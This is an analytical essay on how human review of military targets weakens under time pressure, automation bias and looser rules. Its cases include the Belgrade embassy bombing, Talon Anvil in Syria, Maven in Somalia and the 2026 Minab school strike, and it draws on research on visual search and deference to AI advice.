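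As intelligence improves, reviewers see fewer faulty folders and miss a larger share of them. Suppose analysts reduce the number of faulty folders from 500 in 1,000 to 10. At the miss rates from 2005, reviewers would let through 3 faulty folders instead of 35. The errors that get past review would fall about twelvefold, even though analysts made 50 times fewer mistakes.

More time may not solve this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which the objects were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

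Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes these misses to haste: people who seldom find anything start answering faster, and they catch many of their own misses if they can change an answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. In target review, a chance to withdraw an approval would help a reviewer who had answered too quickly, but not one whose mind had wandered and who had never taken in the target folder.

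All these tasks involve spotting something in an image. A lawyer reading a target folder instead has to notice that a date is old or that two sources are really one, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for that kind of review.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers of AI-generated targets also see what the software recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when taking it would be better.

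Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in some randomly chosen rounds. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well during practice.

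Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time if they knew least about AI, 25 per cent if they were in the middle and 16 per cent if they knew most. These figures don't measure error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

Kahn and her colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials when the AI contradicted their first answer, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right; for trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical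 model gives 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

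Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials. Such rejections can also be deadly. Kahn and her colleagues write that when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Radiologists in another experiment deferred much more. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent and the most experienced readers' from 82 to 46 per cent.

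The two experiments may have produced different results partly because participants saw the advice at different times. Those in the aircraft test gave an answer before seeing any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they judged the image. Officers reviewing a target proposed by software are in the radiologists' position, because the proposal is why they are looking at the person or building at all.

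Neither experiment tested a case where superiors tell staff to trust the software. Kahn and her colleagues point out that if an army's procedures demand more trust than the system's accuracy warrants, the fault is the organisation's, not an individual's bias. This fits the Gaza testimony well. B. might have scored as well as any cadet on the aircraft test, but the army had given staff approval to use Lavender's lists without checking them closely.

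### Hurry and AI advice together

Two recent experiments varied time pressure and AI advice together. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

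The AI made the experts more accurate on average, with or without the countdown. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, bad advice moved an expert from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side. The countdown didn't make this more frequent, but it did seem to increase the size of the error from 19 to 28 percentage points, though there were only 19 such cases in each condition. The experts also relied on the AI more under the countdown. On a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting its estimate, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

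Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew to be 92.3 per cent accurate, and answered again. They changed their answer in 18 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds and in 15 per cent after ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time, but there were only two errors to catch at each viewing time. An earlier version with an easier test found no significant effects.

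With the system's help, accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent. The system alone would have scored 92 per cent, so the results were worse with people having the final say than they would have been without them. This supports the view, which B. more or less held, that a quick human check adds nothing.

But the experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally. In targeting, wrongly rejecting a good target usually delays a strike, while wrongly accepting a bad one may kill a family. The participants also had no information that the system lacked and no way to get any, whereas a target reviewer with enough time can ask for a new photograph. Extra time may also make reviewers more sceptical in general. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong AI advice, but they also rejected more of the right advice. That is a better trade in targeting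 than in most jobs, because accepting a bad target can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

### When software frees time for harder cases

Supporters of these systems can reply that the worked example gives every folder the same 12 minutes, which no sensible manager would do. Software could handle the easy folders and leave people more time for the hard ones.

Using software to choose which folders get reviewed can reduce the number of missed errors. Suppose it picks out the 200 most doubtful of the 1,000 folders, and the reviewers spend an hour on each and let the other 800 through unread. If the 200 contain 80 per cent of the errors, reviewers miss about 2 and another 10 pass unread, for a total of 12, compared with 27 when every folder gets 12 minutes. If the 200 contain only 40 per cent of the errors, about 31 get through, which is worse than reviewing every folder. The software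 has to put nearly half of the errors in the doubtful pile to break even.

Software that sorts target folders using the same data that produced them is likely to miss errors in that data. If an old database still lists a clinic as a missile store, for example, the software would probably put the clinic's folder with those that need little review, because nothing in the folder contradicts the description.

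Managers therefore have to keep checking the easy pile. In the favourable case it contains 10 errors in 800 folders, so a random sample of 80 would include about one, and reviewers might well miss it. It would take many days of sampling to learn whether the sorting works, and someone needs the time and the explicit duty to do it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which means monitoring results across many cases to correct the system rather than stopping a single bad output. Managers can also plant folders with known errors and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This is similar to the method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and would directly measure what reviewers miss.

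Reviewers' capacity can also drop when they need it most. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine. The sailor is busiest in shallow, crowded water, where an attack would also do the most harm. They propose software that estimates the sailor's workload from the vessel's own data and holds back minor alerts at busy times. Because this could teach the sailor to approve whatever the software passes on, they would log every alert it handled alone and require people to check a sample regularly. They have not yet tested whether the vessel's data can predict how well people review.

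Finally, managers have to leave the saved time with the reviewers. Kahn and her colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting operation from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Those 2,000 did much besides review, but saving that much labor could allow far longer checks, a smaller staff or many more targets. If software halves the work in each folder and the commander then doubles the number of folders, the reviewers have no more time for the hard ones than before.

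## How a review weakens while its rules stay in force

Giving reviewers less time is only one way to weaken a check. There are at least seven, and none of them requires anyone to repeal the rule that demands a review:

- Shorter checks: reviewers do the same check in less time or with less material.
- A lower standard of proof: reviewers accept weaker evidence than they used to.
- Delegated approval: leaders pass the decision down to more junior staff.
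- Reclassification: staff move cases into a category that is exempt from most of the review.
- Overridden warnings: someone raises a doubt and the person in charge goes ahead anyway.
- Fewer reviewers: the organisation cuts the number of people who check, or lets the caseload outgrow them.
- Postponed investigation: the organisation puts off finding out what went wrong, so nobody learns which errors the review missed.

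Some of these changes can be sensible. A sergeant close to the fighting may know more about a target than a general in another country, and troops under fire can't wait for a lawyer. In Gaza, the Israeli army combined several of these changes when it cut the time and corroboration it required for Lavender's targets. Earlier American campaigns are a useful comparison because much of the weakening in them happened before the US military had AI that could find targets.

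### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 over its repression in Kosovo, expecting a short campaign. When Yugoslavia held out, the alliance needed far more targets than it had prepared. According to Benjamin Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), the list grew from 169 targets before the war to more than 970 by the end, 78 days later, or about ten new targets a day. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had pressed for a total of 2,000.

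One of the additions came from the CIA, which did not normally assemble target folders. On 7 May, American bombs meant for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency hit the Chinese embassy and killed three Chinese journalists.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had a street address for the headquarters but needed coordinates. In mid-April an officer tried to work them out from three maps, none of which showed the headquarters or the embassy's current location. The officer used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and picked the wrong building, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

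The folder then went through several checks:

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings about the target | Nobody asked how the officer had found the location |
| Reviews at US European Command and the Joint Staff | The folder did not say that the location was uncertain, so reviewers assumed it was accurate |
| Comparison of the coordinates with a database | An analyst had already put the folder's coordinates into the database, so they matched |
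| Search for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby | The databases still had the embassy at its old address, about four miles away |
| Satellite images | No flags or seals marked the building as an embassy |

These five checks relied on the same coordinates and the same out-of-date databases, so an error in either could pass all of them. If the checks had been independent and each had caught 60 per cent of errors, only about 1 per cent of errors would have got past all five (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Nobody was looking for an embassy, so nobody consulted the CIA employees who knew where the embassy was.

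One intelligence officer had doubts. He wasn't working on the target and had heard of it by chance, but he remembered that the headquarters was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported him. He left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he got back on the afternoon of 7 May, he discovered that the building was on that night's list. He phoned Naples again and learned that the aircraft were already on their way.

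The officers in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. The New York Times reported that year that the CIA's inspector general had found that his concerns went unheeded, while the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, blamed miscommunication. Either way, an officer with good grounds for doubt had to find the right person by phone, and raising the doubt did not pause the strike.

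It is hard to tell how much the pace of the campaign contributed. About three weeks passed between the work on the maps and the strike, long enough to check an address, and Tenet said the agency would not use time pressure as an excuse. Inexperience mattered too. This was the only target the CIA selected in the campaign, according to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*, and the agency had no written procedure for the job.

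The pressure probably did more damage in the years before the war than during it. Tenet said that the intelligence agencies had for too long taken people off database maintenance to support current operations, and that maintenance was often the first work cut when resources were tight. An old address in a database causes no trouble until someone relies on it. The remedies he announced included faster database updates, a duty to report when embassies move, and asking other governments where their buildings are. None of these would have let the officer who had doubts stop the aircraft.

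### Talon Anvil and the self-defence label

In the war against Islamic State, the US military changed who could approve a strike, and one of its units changed which strikes got a full review. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described the results in a December 2021 New York Times article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

Early in the campaign, only high-ranking generals could approve strikes, and 74 per cent of flights came back without dropping a weapon, according to a RAND study that the reporters cite. Some of those aircraft were patrolling in case troops needed help, not waiting for permission. The offensive was stalling, and late in 2016 General Stephen Townsend, the new commander, let commanders on the scene approve strikes. In Task Force 9, the special operations unit in charge of the ground offensive in Syria, the authority in practice moved even further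 down, to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant.

These soldiers ran Talon Anvil, the task force's secret strike cell. Its staff, sometimes fewer than 20 people, worked in three shifts and picked targets for drones and other aircraft. Before an offensive strike they still had to identify the enemy and look for civilians, which often meant keeping a drone overhead for hours. Drones were in short supply during the biggest battles, so review capacity depended on drones as well as people.

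Strikes in self-defence faced far fewer restrictions. If allied troops were in imminent danger, Talon Anvil could bypass the lawyers and analysts. Two former members of the task force said that from early 2017 the cell began to label nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the cell reasoned that if it could attack something at the front, it could attack the same sort of thing 100 miles away, because that might reach the front one day. An Air Force officer who reviewed the task force's airstrikes said that about 80 per cent of them carried the label by late 2018.

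Suppose, as an invented example, that an offensive strike needs four hours of drone surveillance and a self-defence strike needs 15 minutes. If 20 of 100 strikes are in self-defence and the cell labels them correctly, it needs 325 hours of surveillance. If it labels 80 of the 100 as self-defence, it needs 100 hours. The relabelling cuts surveillance by more than two-thirds without changing the rules for either category.

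Officials in Iraq had disclosed the exemption during the war, telling Stars and Stripes (2021) that strikes to protect troops in combat went through less stringent procedures. The classified rules warned against using self-defence to get around the stricter process. But they let troops act on "hostile intent" as well as actual attacks, and a former officer said a car driving miles from friendly forces could qualify.

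Many people objected. Pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs, and CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Air Force analysts argued with the cell over whether figures on the screen were fighters or children. One former intelligence officer said that if an analyst didn't see the weapon that would justify a strike, the cell would ask for a different analyst.

The same officer described a mission over the Syrian town of Karama in March 2017. Talon Anvil told the analysts that all civilians had left and asked them to find lots of targets, because it wanted to use up the drone's weapons. The unit bombed a building based on a tip and a vague phone or radio signal. The analysts then watched women and children stagger out, and counted 23 people dead or badly wounded. A Special Operations official told the New York Times that the strikes there killed 16 fighters and no civilians.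 Allied forces did not plan to attack the town for another week, so the enemy was not forcing the unit to hurry.

Much of this account rests on four anonymous officials, though they worked in different parts of the war effort and each dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Several current and former senior officers denied a pattern of recklessness. Another official conceded that the broad authority had led to some bad strikes, but said such strikes were rare and that the unit removed people who showed poor judgment. Townsend blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war". One of the critics said that the vast majority of the cell's strikes killed only enemy fighters.

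### What investigators did afterwards

Nobody knows how rare the bad strikes were, partly because the military did little to find out. Azmat Khan, also writing in the New York Times, obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Often the unit that carried out the strike also assessed it. The team that handled the reports usually had only a few people, and unexamined cases piled up for months.

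In March 2019, American bombs hit a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz. The initial estimate was about 70 dead, and an Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, reported a possible war crime the same day. The task force responsible for the strike carried out its own assessment and counted four civilian deaths. More than two years later, the military's website still listed the case as open. After a newspaper reported on the strike, a Pentagon review cleared the commander of breaking the law of war but criticised the delays in reporting.

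Late investigations weaken later reviews. Until someone tells reviewers that a building they approved as a target was full of families, they have no reason to change how they check the next one.

Hurry may also not fully explain the errors Khan found. At the sites she visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes that staff had planned far in advance. In March 2016, before Townsend's change, officials reviewed a chemical weapons site in Mosul as a target. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby, and the reviewers decided they were only passing through. A representative of the US aid agency warned that the children probably lived there. Officials dismissed the warning, and the strike three days later killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner.

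A year later, in the Syrian town of Tabqa, the military struck two supposed headquarters, each on the basis of a single report that was months old. The folder for one of them included a warning that the evidence was insufficient. The military had time to check further, because commanders had known about both buildings for some time and were waiting for allied troops to advance. But to check for civilians, staff had only a minute of video of one building and less than two minutes of the other. At least ten civilians died in the strikes on the town.

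### Raqqa, where the military followed its rules

Raqqa was Islamic State's capital in Syria until US-backed forces took it in 2017. The Pentagon later asked RAND, a research institute that often works for it, to study why so many civilians had died there. RAND published the study, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, in 2022. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read thousands of pages of reports and strike logs, according to *Civilian Casualties*, an article about the project.

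*Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022) gives a most likely estimate of 774 people killed by the coalition, more than four times the coalition's own figure of 178. But RAND concluded that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which go beyond the law of war. According to Military Times (2022), RAND mainly blamed conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. The coalition had encircled Raqqa and relied on Kurdish allies to clear out fighters who were hiding among the residents. With few Americans on the ground, a longer review of each target folder might not have revealed who was in a basement.

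Most strikes in Raqqa were dynamic, and CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians* describes many as self-defence strikes for partner forces on a compressed timeline. Dynamic strikes had lighter review rules, so compliance with the rules is weaker evidence against the view that civilians died because review had eroded. The lighter rules were proper when a sniper had pinned down a Kurdish platoon. The dispute is over how many strikes were really like that.

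Strike logs may not show whether strikes followed the rules. Air Force lawyers compared Task Force 9's justifications with drone footage and suspected the task force of adding details, such as a man with a gun, that the footage did not show. If the lawyers were right, researchers who relied on such logs could have concluded that strikes complied with the rules when they did not.

Civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria rose sharply from January 2017, but the timing doesn't identify the cause. Crisis Group pointed both to looser restrictions and to the shift towards fighting in cities. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret a comparison by Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, who found that the civilian casualty rate in Syria was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

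### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before and after its arrival, using data from the monitoring group Airwars.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
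| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 therefore correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The second figure is uncertain, because only about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. With numbers this small, the difference in the rate of harm could easily be due to chance.

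The rest can't be attributed to the AI alone, because the rules changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Maven arrived nine months later, so the looser rules covered only the last nine months of the "before" period but all of the "after" period. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes. Either change could have increased strikes and deaths without any new software.

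Later events suggest the rules matter more than the software. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the US carried out a record 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, after Trump loosened the rules again. That was more than the total under presidents Bush, Obama and Biden. The Pentagon had Maven throughout Biden's term, so the software alone doesn't lead to a high tempo, though it could make one easier to sustain once leaders want it.

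A better test would look at deaths month by month, to see whether they rose in March or in December 2017, and would separate the strikes that used AI from those that didn't. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi accepts that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible, and adds that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says its technology helps protect civilians, but the missing records make that just as hard to show.

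Estimates of civilian deaths vary by source. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites the research group New America's estimate of 6 to 31 civilian deaths during Trump's first term. Comparing counts will be harder for the current campaign. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that the US command for Africa had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by early December, but that it stopped sharing its assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

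The software's part is known in one early strike, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), never released the results of a second review. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, and there was little time to find out during the raid.

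### Two explanations from safety research

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an influential model of why safety practices decay. He pictured daily work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation can't cover its costs beyond the first, staff have more work than they can cope with beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers steer away from the first by demanding more output for less money, and staff steer away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see because people notice costs and tiredness every day but may not notice a shrinking safety margin until it has gone.

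Rasmussen argues that having several layers of protection can make this worse. If someone skips one check, the others usually prevent an accident, so skipping it seems harmless. Different people can each skip a different check for reasons that make sense in their own work, until an ordinary mistake gets past all the checks.

If Rasmussen is right, a force that speeds up should first lose the checks that take the most time and whose absence nobody notices straight away. Closing one shortcut should lead people to find another, unless the pressure eases or more reviewers arrive. Replacing the staff should make little difference. Talon Anvil fits this well, since its operators rotated roughly every four months but the self-defence label stayed in use. The neglected databases behind the Belgrade bombing also fit his account.

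The American sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. The design did not allow for any damage, so the first case was a warning sign. But the shuttle had returned safely. The engineers studied the damage, decided there was enough safety margin and accepted it. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

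The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold. They couldn't prove that it was unsafe, NASA managers challenged them, and their own managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that the managers had followed the procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, and that they were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

If Vaughan is right, insiders will sincerely believe their review is sound and cite past successes as proof, while outsiders will be the first to object. More time would not fix the problem, because insiders would spend it confirming what they already believed. The 2016 Mosul strike seems to fit this account. The reviewers were not in a great hurry, and the person who saw the danger came from an aid agency. One of Talon Anvil's critics also said he had seen so many civilian deaths that he came to accept them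 as part of the job.

But other evidence about Talon Anvil fits Vaughan's explanation badly. Two of the officials said the cell had drone cameras turned away just before strikes, apparently to avoid leaving evidence. People who believe their conduct is normal have little reason to hide it. The operators may have thought the strikes were justified and the rules foolish, but that is closer to knowingly breaking a rule than to forgetting its purpose.

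The embassy bombing fits both theories poorly in one respect. The CIA had never put together a target this way before, so it had no established practice that could drift and no run of lucky escapes to reassure it. Raqqa is also a problem for them if RAND was right about the main causes, because better review would then have prevented only some of the deaths.

Neither theory is needed to explain the March 2017 change in Somalia, where the US president reportedly dropped the near-certainty rule in a single decision.

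## Overridden warnings: the strike on the Minab school in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The target list identified the building as part of a naval base. Senior commanders reportedly overrode warnings that the targeting software had issued before the strike, whereas in the Belgrade case one officer's doubts reached the right people too late to stop the aircraft.

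The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces hit the school by mistake. The US is also the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk missiles. The evidence about the building comes mostly from satellite images and public records, which outsiders can check, while the evidence about the warnings comes from anonymous officials.

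### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After the first day, that works out at

(13,000 − 1,000) ÷ 28 days ≈ 430 targets a day,

which is almost exactly Israel's average in Gaza over the first five weeks of the 2023 war. The pace may have varied a lot. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* gives a figure of just over 2,000 targets after six days, so either the early counts were incomplete or the pace dropped to about 200 a day and later more than doubled.

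The first wave of bombing lasted until 7 April and killed at least 2,362 civilians, according to official figures cited by Amnesty International USA. The United States had spent decades building its list of targets in Iran. By July, about five months after the bombing began, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as head of US Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted".

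### What Maven and Claude did

American planners used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The news site Semafor reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) that users plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

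Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role in the campaign differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets, but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* makes the strongest claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

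Some of these may be different descriptions of the same work. If an officer asks a model which sites in a district deserve attention and it returns a list, people might call that list either a summary or target selection.

None of the accounts establishes that either system proposed the school. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a fixed site that had probably been on Central Command's list for years, and planners drew on preselected lists for the opening strikes, according to a July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026). The building might well have been on the first day's list even if Maven had never existed.

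### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images analyzed by The New York Times show that between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the nearby watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The site also gained blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school had been online for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

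The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the data on potential targets, still labelled the building as military. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

In 2019, one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports a similar account from an anonymous US official, who said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press may have relied on some of the same sources.

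The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Before the war, Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times. When such data is old, officers are supposed to check it against pictures from the agency that analyses satellite imagery. The pictures they used were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, at least two years after the fence and the sports field appeared, so their age alone can't explain the mistake. Either nobody examined the pictures closely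 or those who did weren't checking for a school.

### Warnings set aside for "expediency"

On 7 July 2026, Zachary Cohen reported for CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings, shown in critical databases, that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Three anonymous sources described the warnings, and two of them said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026). Common Dreams, recounting the same report, writes that the information was flagged as something that "needed to be re-vetted", and that the commanders did not want to delay the target lists significantly at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

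The 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction directed commands to remove targets with outdated intelligence from the target list. If CNN's sources are right, the software was applying something like that rule, and commanders kept the targets on the list anyway.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether the command sent them to the intelligence agencies for optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

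The alerts were also fairly vague. They concerned the age of the data, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them identified the building as a school. They seem to have applied to many targets, since the law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many of them was more than a decade old. A commander who sees the same alert on hundreds of targets learns little about any one of them, which makes the alert easier to dismiss. But dismissing it meant accepting the risk of a serious mistake on every target that carried it.

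The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Before CNN's report, Just Security argued that relying on data years out of date was hard to reconcile with this duty, because the building was stationary and its new use was visible in public satellite images. Commanders who ignored an explicit prompt to recheck are in an even weaker legal position. But Just Security also said that criminal responsibility for a war crime was unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification, and a general alert about old data probably doesn't count as such a warning.

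### The strike and the number of dead

The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles arrived. At least two hit the school, or three by some accounts. A teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute after the first, which would have left nobody time to reconsider.

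The death tolls vary by source and date:

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times in March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 | no breakdown |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

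Airwars (2026) provides the best supported figure because the group identified all 157 people by name. The prosecutor's total, which includes a six-month-old fetus, is almost the same. It also deserves some weight because it was lower than the figure already in circulation, and Iran's government had little to gain from a lower figure. Iranian negotiators and footballers kept using 168 after the prosecutor revised it. The total of 182 may come from someone who thought the 168 were all children and added the adults.

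### Would a fresh check have caught the error?

Another review before the strike probably would have caught the error, though this is less certain than it seems in hindsight. The school was visible from above and easy to find online, and one analyst had spotted it seven years earlier. But other people had reviewed the building and missed it. Albergotti's sources described the changes in the satellite images as subtle, and said that reviewers who believed they were looking at a base had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Reviewers would normally have looked over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and if they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare the images.

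Much depends on what reviewers thought they were checking. A reviewer confirming that a known base is still there may only glance at a cluster of buildings, while one who has just learned that the entry is years out of date has more reason to ask what each building is used for now. The alerts warranted the second kind of check, which is also more likely to reveal a playground.

The result then has to reach the target list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fresh check had an 80 per cent chance of noticing the school, a 90 per cent chance of getting the correction into the target database, and a 90 per cent chance of persuading the commander to remove the building. The chance of sparing it would be

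0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65 per cent.

The analyst in 2019 succeeded at the first of these steps, but the correction got lost at the second. The result of a check prompted by an alert in the targeting platform would have been harder to lose, because the people building the target list would have been waiting for it.

Removing the school from the target list might not have been enough to protect the children. The school stood inside the same walled compound as the base, and the missiles hit at least five buildings there, according to the Associated Press. Planners who knew about the school would still have had to estimate the danger to it from strikes on nearby buildings, and perhaps attack at night, when it was empty.

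If half of the first 1,000 targets carried an alert, the 20 reviewers in the worked example could have spent an hour rechecking each one within two and a half days. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack, so they could have started earlier to limit the delay.

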